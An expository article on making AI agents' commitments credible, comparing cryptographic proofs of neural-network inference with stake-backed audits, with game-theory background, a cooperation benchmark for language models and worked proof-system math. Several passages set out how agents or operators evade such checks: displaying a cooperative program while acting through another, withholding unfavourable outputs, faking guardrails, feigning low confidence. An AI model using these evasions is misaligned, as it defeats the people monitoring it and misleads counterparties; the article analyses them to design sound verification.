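# Cryptographic proof and penalty-backed monitoring as ways to make AI agents' commitments credible

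## Commitments between software agents and two ways to back them

A commitment device binds an agent to a stated rule of action so that others can rely on it. Examples include a shop's money-back guarantee and a contract with a deposit. Software agents, meaning programs that buy, bid, negotiate or share resources on behalf of a person or a company, need commitment devices too. Such an agent can announce any rule, but the people and programs it deals with usually cannot see the machine it runs on, so they need some other reason to think it follows that rule.

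There are two main ways to supply that reason. The agent's operator can attach to each result a cryptographic proof that the promised program produced it. Alternatively, everyone can accept results as they arrive, check some of them, and take money from anyone caught cheating.

### A promise worth breaking

Game theorists usually introduce the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

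| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Each would give up the option of defecting if the other did too, but neither has a way to do this that the other can trust.

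A penalty can make cooperation the better choice. The gain from defection, Δ, is how much more a party earns by breaking its commitment once without being caught than by keeping it. Against a cooperator, Δ is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose each agent locks up a stake S beforehand, money that it forfeits if someone shows that it defected, and an auditor checks any given play with probability c, the audit rate. A defector loses c × S on average, so cooperating earns more when c × S is greater than 2. At an audit rate of 0.1, the stake must be above 20. With a stake of 25, defecting on a cooperator earns an average of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. The same stake also deters defection against a defector, where the gain is only 1. This calculation assumes that an audit never misses a defection and that the agent cares about its average earnings.

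Both agents have to be bound. If only A locks up a stake, B knows that A will cooperate, and B collects 5 by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among AI systems, makes the general point that a conditional commitment can overcome the prisoner's dilemma but an unconditional one cannot. In the example, the condition is that neither stake takes effect until both are in place.

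### Agents that read each other's code

The commitment "I will cooperate if you will" is hard to define because each side is waiting for the other, but computer programs can express it exactly. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Tennenholtz proved that a more elaborate program of this kind works in any game. It can support any outcome of the players' independently chosen strategies, as long as each player gets at least what it could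 secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The identical-text test is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which a stray comment in one copy of the code turns cooperation into defection. Later programs search for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defect unless they find one. These programs can cooperate with partners written differently from themselves, and no opponent can exploit them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives this theory computer-checked foundations.

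*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the analysis from programs to voluntary commitment devices more generally. It proves that for any finite two-player game there is a single set of these devices whose equilibria reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least its secure minimum. That includes outcomes for which the players must randomise together, which Tennenholtz's result leaves out. Results of this type are traditionally called folk theorems, and game theorists first knew them from repeated games.

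Each device responds to the other device, not to the action it produces. Conditions based on actions can be impossible to satisfy together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, for example, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues illustrate a device that works with a divorce that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, and flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse for either spouse than the alternatives, and when both spouses do so, the two sides cooperate.

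Both results assume that the code shown is the code run. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer receives the programs and executes exactly those. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the definition of the game fixes how one device responds to another, so nobody can tamper with it. A real operator, however, could display one program and run another, or change the program after the inspection. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists this problem among the obstacles to this approach.

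Companies guard the weights of their models, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical. Duclaux and colleagues similarly call full transparency a strong assumption, because outsiders can often query a deployed model but cannot look inside it. An operator therefore needs a way to commit to a program in advance without publishing it, and a way to assure others that this program is the one that ran.

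### What binding agreements do for language models

Commitment devices would matter little if real agents cooperated without them or could not use them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested both possibilities on six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

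The models played four games in which individual and joint interests conflict: a prisoner's dilemma (with milder payoffs than those above), a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points. They ran almost every match-up three times under each of several arrangements, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

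The experimenters also simulated selection. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more took up a larger share of the population, roughly as users might gradually switch to agents that do well for them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One meeting, no history | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, full | New partners; players see a partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.227 | not computed |
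| Reputation, simple | New partners; players see only a partner's own record | 0.321 | not computed |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again, with probability 0.8 of another round | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | Players may hand their move to a mediator with a published plan | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection removed it. Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of what full cooperation would have earned. Each model wrote and proposed a contract, the models voted, and the winning contract applied if the players accepted it.

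In the later *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde stresses that the benchmark ranks particular implementations, and that reputations might do better if presented differently. He tentatively suggests that contracts lead because they state the changed incentives outright, whereas reputations have to be interpreted.

Enforcement in these experiments was perfect and free, which matters more for the question of credibility than the ranking does. The payments in a contract changed the players' scores directly, and the experimenters' software made the mediator follow its published plan. The figures therefore measure what a commitment is worth once everyone can rely on it, but don't show how to make it reliable. Repetition came close to full cooperation after selection without any enforcement, so agents that expect to keep meeting the same partner may have little use for a commitment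 device. The case for one is strongest in single dealings between strangers.

### Proof, or monitoring and penalties

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, asked how a commitment keeps its integrity once deployed, which such models take for granted. Integrity here means that the computation carried out is the one the agent committed to. Most of them work at blockchain organisations, and they had watched automated traders exploit weak commitments for large sums. They distinguish building integrity in with cryptographic tools from "optimistic reliance on monitoring and penalizing defection". A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it can host smart contracts, programs that move money according to fixed rules.

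Both methods usually start with a hash commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from some data and published in advance, which fixes the data without revealing them. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar commitment in a footnote, where a player announces a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can work out which, but the player cannot change it later and can prove it at any time by showing the factors. A hash can fix a file of any size in this way, including the weights of a neural network. Anyone who later receives the weights can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one, and in practice nobody can find different weights that give the same fingerprint. However, a hash does not show that those weights produced a particular output.

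The cryptographic route uses a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). The *prover*, the party that ran the computation, produces a short proof of a claim such as "the network with this fingerprint, given this input, returned this output". The *verifier* checks the proof with far less computation than it would take to repeat the inference, which is the run of the trained network that produced the output. The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes the check. Designers of proof systems aim for about one in 2^100, which is negligible as long as the system and its code contain no mistakes. The prover has to do extra computation, measured by the proving overhead m, which is the computation needed to prove an inference divided by the computation needed to run it.

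An optimistic method skips the proof. The other side accepts the result by default, but anyone may dispute it for a limited time, called the challenge window. The agent backs the result with its stake. If someone shows that the agent cheated, a smart contract automatically takes a fraction α of the stake, which is called slashing. The condition from the prisoner's dilemma then becomes c × α × S > Δ, so an agent that would lose only half its stake has to lock up twice as much. Sun and colleagues describe the same logic with two cars at a junction. A driver whose signal says to go carefully can gain 1 by speeding, so a credible promise to destroy more than 1 if the driver speeds keeps the driver to the signal.

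A verifier that requires proofs never accepts the output of the wrong program. An optimistic method that audits 10% of results accepts 90% of false ones, so it relies on the penalty to deter the agent from submitting them.

### What Ostrom found in villages

For the optimistic approach, Sun and colleagues cite Ostrom's *Governing the commons* (1990). Ostrom studied communities that share a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground or an irrigation system, which many people draw on and any of them can overuse. In the chapter *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, she states the commitment problem in nearly the same way as the calculation above. A farmer whose crop is drying out compares the return from keeping to the water rota, C, with the return from breaking it, B, less any sanction, S. The farmer complies if C > B − S. With C = 3 and B = 5, the sanction again has to be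 above 2. Someone has to notice the theft before the farmer can be sanctioned, and Ostrom writes, "Without monitoring, there can be no credible commitment".

She then looked at arrangements that had lasted for generations, including Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The users monitored each other or hired guards who answered to them. Monitoring often took little effort because the rules placed people with a reason to watch where they could easily do so. For example, the farmer next in line for water waits by the channel for the current turn to end. Guards also had reasons to do the job well. In the Spanish systems they kept part of the fines, and in Japan they kept the sake they collected from offenders.

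Ostrom was surprised by how low the first penalties were. Sanctions were graduated, from a trivial fine to banishment for repeat offenders. She argued that most users were willing to comply as long as most others did. Catching an occasional offender stopped the theft, showed everyone that the monitoring worked, and hurt the offender's reputation somewhat, so the fine could be small. She had picked these cases because they survived, and she called the principles she drew from them speculative.

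The monitoring carries over to software more easily than the small fines do. Ostrom's farmers expected their children to work the same plots, so they had reason to protect their reputations. A software agent with a bad reputation can return under a new identity, and Sun and colleagues note that agents are more prone than people to do this. Where reputation matters so little, most of the deterrence has to come from the locked-up money, and a token first fine would deter almost nobody.

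Ostrom also recorded a case where ordinary monitoring was not enough. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the guards and farmers became so tempted to break the dikes that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended. She wrote that full compliance is essential when one breach can do that much harm and bring that much gain.

### Three claims from 2023

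In their two-paragraph comparison, Sun and colleagues make three claims, which the sections below test against later evidence. First, they say that real deployments tend to use the optimistic approach because of technical constraints on the alternative. Second, they say that generating a proof takes 10 to 20 times the inference time on an ordinary processor for networks the size of MobileNet, an image classifier small enough for a phone, or GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Third, they say that optimistic methods fall short when payoffs have fat tails, meaning that very large gains are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

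They gave little evidence for either claim. The cost figure comes from a single 2022 paper about networks that are tiny by 2026 standards, and newer measurements differ. The claim about fat tails rests on one incident, a loss of $20 million, though the reasoning behind it is easy to follow. A stake of 25 with an audit rate of 0.1 deters an agent that can gain 2 by defecting. But if one deal in a thousand offers a gain of 2,000, and the agent can recognise that deal, the same stake won't deter it from defecting then. Deterring it at the same audit rate would take a stake above 20,000, which would have to stay locked up during all the ordinary deals too.

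## What a check on a commitment must cover

Suppose the owner of a trading agent promises, "My agent will choose its bid by running model M on the public order book." The order book is an exchange's list of current offers to buy and sell. The owner keeps this promise only if five links all hold:

1. The model that runs is M, the one whose fingerprint the owner published.
2. The order book that M receives is genuine and complete.
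3. The machine carries out M's computation correctly.
4. The agent places the bid that M returned.
5. The agent and its owner have no other channel through which to bid.

Whoever runs the machine can attack most of these. According to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), the operator can replace the model, tamper with its inputs, invent or withhold outputs, or show only the convenient ones. The paper also cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money.

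The table compares what a SNARK and an audit can do about each link. In an audit, someone reruns M on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the bid.

| Link | What a SNARK shows | What an audit shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights match the fingerprint | The same, if the auditor gets the weights | Whether M is any good |
| Inputs | M ran on the stated input | The bid fits the recorded input | Whether that was the real, current order book |
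| Computation | M's steps were correct | The rerun agrees, for the bids checked | Bids that no auditor checked |
| Action | M returned this number | The agent bid this number, if the auditor has the exchange's records | What the agent did, if nobody has those records |
| Other channels | Nothing | Whatever the auditor happens to find | Accounts that nobody has connected to the owner |

### The model and the computation

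A SNARK covers both the model and the computation. An audit can do the same for the bids it checks, but only with the owner's help. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents that use tools, describes a proof that takes less computation because it covers only the comparison between the original output and the rerun, without revealing either one. This proof does not show that M produced the rerun, so everyone has to trust whoever ran it.

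*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model can run exactly as promised and still give a wrong answer, so even a perfect proof doesn't show that M's answer is right. A bidder that runs its model as promised has kept its commitment even if the model forecasts badly.

Many models also pick their output partly at random. An owner could run M twenty times, keep the bid the owner likes best and attach a valid proof to that one, so the promise has to fix where the random numbers come from.

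Some counterparties don't care which program chose the bid, as long as the bid stays within a limit. For these cases, Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that the parties write their policy as a logical formula and that each action come with a short proof that it satisfies the formula. If the policy is "never bid more than 1 per cent above the best offer", nobody has to prove that M was run. The remaining links matter as much as before, because the limit depends on the real best offer and binds only the bids that pass through the check.

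### A car that misreads its signal

The junction game from Sun and colleagues shows how the input link can fail while the program stays intact. A traffic light signals each of two cars to go fast, go with caution or stop. The table shows how often the light sends each pair of signals and the cars' payoffs if both obey.

| Signal to car A | Signal to car B | How often | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
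| Fast | Stop | 1 trip in 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Stop | Fast | 1 trip in 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Caution | Stop | 1 trip in 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stop | Caution | 1 trip in 6 | 2 | 6 |

Each car earns 4.33 on average. A car that gets "caution" knows that the other will stop, so it earns 6 by obeying and 7 by going fast.

Suppose both owners install the same program, which checks that the other car runs an identical copy and then follows the light, much as in Tennenholtz's construction. Each owner can inspect the other's code and find nothing wrong. But one car might read "caution" as "fast", because it learned to or because its owner tampered with it. Its program then correctly carries out the wrong instruction, and the car gains 1. This happens on one trip in six, which raises the car's average to 4.5. The other car earns 2 either way, so it can't detect the misreading from its own results.

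A SNARK for this run would pass, because the program did return "fast" on the input "fast". An audit that reran the program on the car's own log would pass too. To catch the car, someone has to compare its log or speed with the signal the light sent, so a penalty for speeding works only if whoever imposes it can observe that signal.

The source could fix this by signing its data. For example, the exchange could sign each state of the order book, and the proof could then also show that M's input carries a valid signature. For sites that do not sign their data, Grigor and colleagues use notarised transcripts, in which a third party vouches for what the site sent over an encrypted connection. They built a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision, and the overhead of notarised calls was typically below three times a direct call. Their design assumes that the outside services are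 honest, including the one that runs the language model, so it does not prove the model's computation. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines authenticated web data with a proof of how the agent processed it.

A signature shows where data came from, but the source may be corrupt. In the junction game, a car could bribe the light's operator to send it the "fast" signal, which is worth 7 to the car instead of an average of 4.33. Because the signals are random, a single "fast" signal doesn't prove a bribe. Signatures also don't guarantee completeness. An agent could collect ten signed order books over a minute and run M on the one that suits it, unless it has promised to use a particular one, such as the last before the bid.

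### Acting through another program

Even with a proof that M returned 102, the agent can bid a different amount. If the exchange publishes bids, anyone can compare the agent's bid with M's output. An exchange could also reject any bid without a valid proof.

Bids that bypass M are harder to deal with. Nisan Stiennon raised the general objection in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about how AI systems might use cryptography to cooperate. An AI could write a program that cooperates if its partner does, present it as "my source code", wait for the partner to cooperate, and then defect. Every proof about the program can be valid, but the proofs show only that the AI has a cooperative program, not that the program controls the AI's actions. Companies can do something similar. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who declares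 a public safety filter for a private agent, then answers users without the filter or with an altered version.

Stiennon thought combining secure enclaves, secure boot, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs could close the gap. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor that can attest to the program it runs, and secure boot stops a machine from starting unapproved software. These measures establish what runs on one machine, but the owner may have another machine that they don't cover.

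Restricting the money is easier than restricting the agent. The owner can put funds in escrow with a smart contract that releases them only for bids with a valid proof that M chose them. Only M's bids can then spend the money, so it doesn't matter which program is "really" the agent. Alternatively, the program can hold the only usable copy of a signing key. *Liquefaction* (2024) calls this key encumbrance. An enclave keeps the key under a program's control, and even the owner cannot use it directly. The paper describes how a voter could rent a voting key to a briber, who would pay because the voter can no longer override the vote. An honest commitment needs the same assurance that the owner cannot override the program.

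Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, apply the idea to agents in regulated firms. In their design, one component proposes actions, a gateway allows or denies them, an effector carries them out, and a recorder signs the log. The log is complete because only the effector holds the credentials to act. They treat this exclusive access as an assumption about deployment, which cryptography cannot guarantee. If an employee keeps a spare password, the log can pass every check and still miss what the employee did with it.

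Escrow and exclusive keys constrain only the funds and accounts they cover, so the owner can still open another account with other money and bid there. A promise that "every bid from this account comes from M" is therefore much easier to check than "every bid of mine comes from M". Promises to forget have the same weakness. *Conditional Recall* notes that software agents could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it.

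### When the rule must stay secret

An owner may be willing to follow M but not to reveal it, since a rival who knew M could predict M's bids. The traditional solution is a trusted go-between. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recall that Goethe left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer while a publisher made an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

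Their paper, titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* in an earlier version, shows how to replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller first publishes a commitment to a hidden rule, along with a proof that the rule has certain properties. The buyers then state what the item is worth to them. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the hidden rule produces it.

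In the simplest case, the rule is a single price. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 5, which is 101 in binary. Both sides know two numbers, g and h, drawn at random from a large set in which nobody can feasibly work out which power of g equals h. For each binary digit, the seller picks a random exponent r and publishes gʳ if the digit is 0 or hʳ if it is 1. Either way, the published number looks like a random member of the set, so the buyer learns nothing. The seller cannot change a digit later, because she would have to write the same published number as both a power of g and a power of h, and from that she could work out which power of g equals h.

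If the buyer reports a value of 6, the sale goes ahead at 5, and the seller reveals the exponents so that the buyer can check each digit. If the buyer reports 1, there is no sale, and the seller only has to show that the price is at least 2. A three-digit binary number is at least 2 exactly when its first or second digit is 1. The seller therefore uses a standard procedure to prove that she knows an exponent of h for at least one of the first two published numbers, without revealing which one. The buyer learns only that the price is above 1.

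The proof of properties matters because buyers might lose out by being honest under a hidden rule. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a seller who charges one price for a 50 per cent chance of getting the item and a second price for the other 50 per cent. The buyer gets nothing if half her stated value is below the first price, and gets the item for certain if half her stated value covers each price. If the prices are 4 and 2, a buyer who truthfully reports a value of 7 gets nothing, because 3.5 is less than 4. If she claims 8, she gets the item for 6 and gains 1. A buyer can gain by lying only when the first price is higher than the second, so the seller proves beforehand that the first price is no higher, without revealing either price.

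Rules that involve chance need one more step. The seller commits to some random digits, the buyer then chooses her own, and the two sets together determine the draw. The draw is fair as long as one of them chose at random. The same procedure could stop the operator of the traffic light from selling favourable signals, and the trading agent's owner from rerunning M until it produced a bid the owner liked.

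Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a protocol exists for any such rule that a program can express. Their pricing examples are light enough to run on a smartwatch, though a neural network takes far more computation. A failed check exposes a breach but does not make the seller hand over the goods, so someone else must impose any punishment. The protocol also handles only properties that people can state precisely and prove. "M does not collude with other bidders" is much harder to state than "no buyer gains by lying", which has an agreed definition, and harder still to prove for a large network. Canetti and colleagues accept that checking whether a rule respects the spirit of a law may require someone to inspect the rule.

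An audit usually requires trusting a third party again, as Goethe had to trust his lawyer. The auditor needs M's weights for the rerun and could leak them. The owner can reduce that risk by requiring the rerun to happen inside attested hardware, but then both sides have to trust the hardware. But a human auditor looking at the model may notice a problem that nobody thought to put into a formula.

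### When the agent does not answer

Grigor and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only results that eventually arrive, because whoever runs the machine can always delay or suppress an output. Withholding an output can be profitable, as when an owner runs M, dislikes the bid and reports a technical fault. If withholding carries no penalty, the owner can choose whether to keep the promise.

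One response is to treat silence as a sign of guilt. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that a company or government has no good reason to refuse a check that reveals none of its legitimate secrets. The essay's best example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that ignored a method for proving that it held its customers' deposits and turned out to have spent billions of dollars of them. But the strength of this inference depends on the check available. A commenter replied that account balances are an easy case, and doubted that anyone could practically prove in zero knowledge that a cloud provider does not train on its customers' data. Honest owners also fall silent when proofs are expensive or machines break down.

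A commitment should therefore set a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Everyone can see a missing bid, so the penalty only has to exceed what the owner gains by staying silent. If that gain is 2, a penalty of 3 is enough, whereas a hidden defection worth 2 needed a stake above 20 at an audit rate of 0.1.

The penalty for refusing an audit has to be as large as the penalty for failing one. With a stake of 25 and the same audit rate, suppose an agent can refuse an audit by paying 5. An agent that cheats then loses 0.5 on average and gains 2, so the stake no longer deters cheating. Honest agents also lose money under this rule when a genuine fault spoils an audit. If that happens in one audit in a hundred and an honest agent forfeits its whole stake each time, it loses an average of 0.025 per play.

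Some rules let the agent decline, for example when M is too unsure to bid. *Confidential Guardian* describes how a provider can abuse this by making a model report low confidence for particular people while it stays accurate, so that turning them away looks like caution. A proof of inference alone would not reveal this, because the committed model really does report low confidence. The proposed defence also uses a reference dataset to test whether the model is right more often than its stated confidence implies. That can work only if the dataset includes people like those the provider wants to turn away.

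## How a SNARK proves that a neural network was run

A SNARK can prove two of the five links in the trading agent's promise: that the committed model M ran, and that the machine carried out M's steps correctly. The prover records every intermediate value of the run, and the verifier asks a few random questions about these values instead of rerunning the model. The prover can almost never answer correctly unless all the values are consistent with one another.

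Systems for language models follow roughly these steps, though they differ in the details.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Quantise | Floating-point weights | Integer weights and an exact integer program |
| Write equations | The integer program | Equations linking inputs, weights, intermediate values and outputs |
| Commit | The weights, and the intermediate values of one run | Short fingerprints |
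| Prove matrix products | Claims about whole matrices | Claims about one number from each matrix |
| Prove nonlinear functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs, and public tables | Claims about a few committed numbers |
| Remove the conversation | The verifier's questions and the prover's answers | A single file that anyone can check |

### From floating-point numbers to integers

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers change the order depending on which other requests they are handling, so the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt. Occasionally the difference changes a token (a word or part of a word),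 and then every later token may change too. A proof, however, needs a function with exactly one correct output, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a proof system for language models.

Quantisation produces such a function by replacing real numbers with integers. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues write a real number x as S(q − z), where q is an integer, S is a scale and z is the integer that stands for zero. Suppose z is 0, the weights are 0.31 and −0.12, and the inputs are 1.5 and 2.0. With a scale of 0.01 for the weights and 0.1 for the inputs, the weights become 31 and −12 and the inputs become 15 and 20. The weighted sum is 31 × 15 − 12 × 20 = 225 in units of 0.001, or 0.225, the same as with the original numbers.

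The next layer takes inputs in units of 0.1, so the program has to divide 225 by 100 and round the result to 2, which turns 0.225 into 0.2. Real systems use finer scales, but they also round after almost every matrix product, and the proof has to cover each rounding.

Proof systems do their arithmetic on these integers in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and the result of each operation is replaced by its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 is 9, and −12 is 89. Division also works. For example, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which counts as 1. As in ordinary algebra, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. Most of the error bounds below come from that fact.

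Using remainders could also let a prover pass off a wrong result. With p = 101, the product 15 × 7 = 105 counts as 4, so a prover could claim that the true product is 4. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses a 254-bit prime, far larger than any value in its network. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because arithmetic with small numbers is faster. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of that prime. Solberg therefore adds a bound for every quantity and proves that, under these bounds, an equation holds in the field only if it also holds for ordinary integers.

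### Writing the run as equations

The prover and verifier next need a list of equations that the recorded values satisfy only if the run was correct. Kang and colleagues arrange the values in a large grid. If the columns are a, b and c, the rule a × b − c = 0 requires the third number in each row to be the product of the first two. A column of zeros and ones switches the rule on only in the rows that need it. Another rule checks a whole weighted sum, like the one that gave 225.

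Rounding becomes an equation too. The prover supplies the quotient 2 and the remainder 25, and the verifier needs to know that 225 = 100 × 2 + 25 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without the second condition, a prover could claim a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 125. Qu and colleagues call a value that the prover supplies this way "advice". The equations only have to confirm the quotient, without reproducing the division.

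The list is very long for a real model. When Sable proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, on 16,384 tokens, the prover commits to about 600 billion values, which is too many for the verifier to read.

### Committing to weights and intermediate values

A Merkle tree fixes all these values, as an ordinary hash would, but lets the verifier check one of them without the entire file. The prover hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. To reveal one value out of about a million, the prover sends that value and 20 hashes along its path to the root.

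Spot checks would still miss a prover who altered just one value, so the prover treats the list as a polynomial. For a list of two values, v₀ and v₁, the polynomial is f(x) = (1 − x)v₀ + xv₁. It equals v₀ at x = 0 and v₁ at x = 1. At x = 5 it equals −4v₀ + 5v₁, which depends on both values. A list of 2ᵏ values becomes a polynomial in k variables in the same way. Changing any one value changes the polynomial at almost every point, so evaluating it at a single random point can test the whole list.

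A polynomial commitment is a fingerprint of such a polynomial. It lets the prover state the value of f at any point the verifier chooses and prove that the value is right without sending the list. Solberg builds one by doubling the list's length with a Reed–Solomon code, a kind of error-correcting code, and putting the result in Merkle trees. The encodings of two different lists differ in at least half their places, so checks at a moderate number of random places will catch an inconsistent prover.

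The prover commits to the weights once per model and to the intermediate values once per run. In Sable, anyone with an open model's weights can recompute the commitment and compare it with the published one. Kang and colleagues instead include a calculation of the hidden weights' hash in the proof. Either way, the weights in the equations must match the published commitment or hash, which establishes the "model" link.

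The prover has to commit to its values before learning the verifier's random questions, or it could choose values that happen to pass.

### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications, but in the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much faster way to check a product that someone else has computed.

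Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and calculates A(Br) and Cr. Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), so the two agree. If the prover changes the 50 in C to 52, Cr becomes (63, 147) and the check fails.

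The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications. With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

A wrong C can still pass for some choices of r. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D contains a nonzero entry d, and the check passes only if that row times r is zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the entry that multiplies d makes this product zero. So if the verifier draws the entries of r at random from a field with |F| elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|F|. In the example, the only nonzero entry of D is −2, in the bottom right corner, so the altered C passes only if the second entry of r is 0.

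With Solberg's prime, this probability is about one in 2 billion, which is too high if the prover can try many times. Proof systems therefore draw their random numbers from a larger field built on top of the small one. In Sable, the larger fields have about 2^124 and 2^248 elements.

The verifier still needs all three matrices to run Freivalds' check. It would have to download the model's weights and all the intermediate values, which the owner may want to keep secret.

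### Sum-check, round by round

The sum-check protocol reduces the same claim to one number from each matrix, and the prover can then reveal those numbers through the commitments. Qu and colleagues use a version that Justin Thaler designed for matrix products.

Turning a matrix into a polynomial gives it entries at positions outside the original matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, these entries continue the existing pattern in a straight line. Rows and columns are numbered from 0. The rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), so "row 2" is (5, 6). The columns of B are (5, 7) and (6, 8), so "column 3" is (8, 10). The usual rule for multiplying matrices still holds at these positions. It gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100 for the entry of C at row 2 and column 3, and extending C in the same way also gives 100.

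The verifier picks the position at random, here row 2 and column 3, and the prover claims that the entry there is 100. They then check the sum 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial whose value at Y = 0 is the first term of the sum and whose value at Y = 1 is the second. Here it is (5 + Y)(8 + 2Y) = 40 + 18Y + 2Y².
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 40 + 60 = 100.
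3. The verifier picks a random value for Y, say 4. The polynomial gives 40 + 72 + 32 = 144.
4. The prover opens the commitments to show that A has 9 at row 2, column 4, and B has 16 at row 4, column 3. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover had changed the 50 in C to 52. The entry at row 2 and column 3 would then be 112, so the prover would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 112. It might send 40 + 24Y + 8Y². At Y = 4 this gives 264, but the commitments still give 144. The verifier would also catch the prover at any other value of Y except 0 and −1, the only points where the false polynomial agrees with the true one.

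Larger matrices need more rounds. If n = 2ᵏ, the sum has n terms, which k binary digits are enough to number. In the first round, the prover replaces the first digit with Y, adds up the terms over all values of the other digits, and sends the resulting quadratic polynomial. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, then picks a random number r₁. The polynomial's value at r₁ becomes the claim for the second round, which handles the second digit the same way. After k rounds no digits are left, and the verifier needs only one number from A and one from B.

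A prover with a false claim has to send a false quadratic, which agrees with the true one at no more than two points. The prover's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 2/|F| in each round and at most 2 log₂ n / |F| over the whole sum-check. The random choice of row and column at the start can add up to another 2 log₂ n / |F|. For n = 4,096 there are 12 rounds, so the sum-check's error is at most 24/|F|, which is less than one in 2^119 in a field of 2^124 elements.

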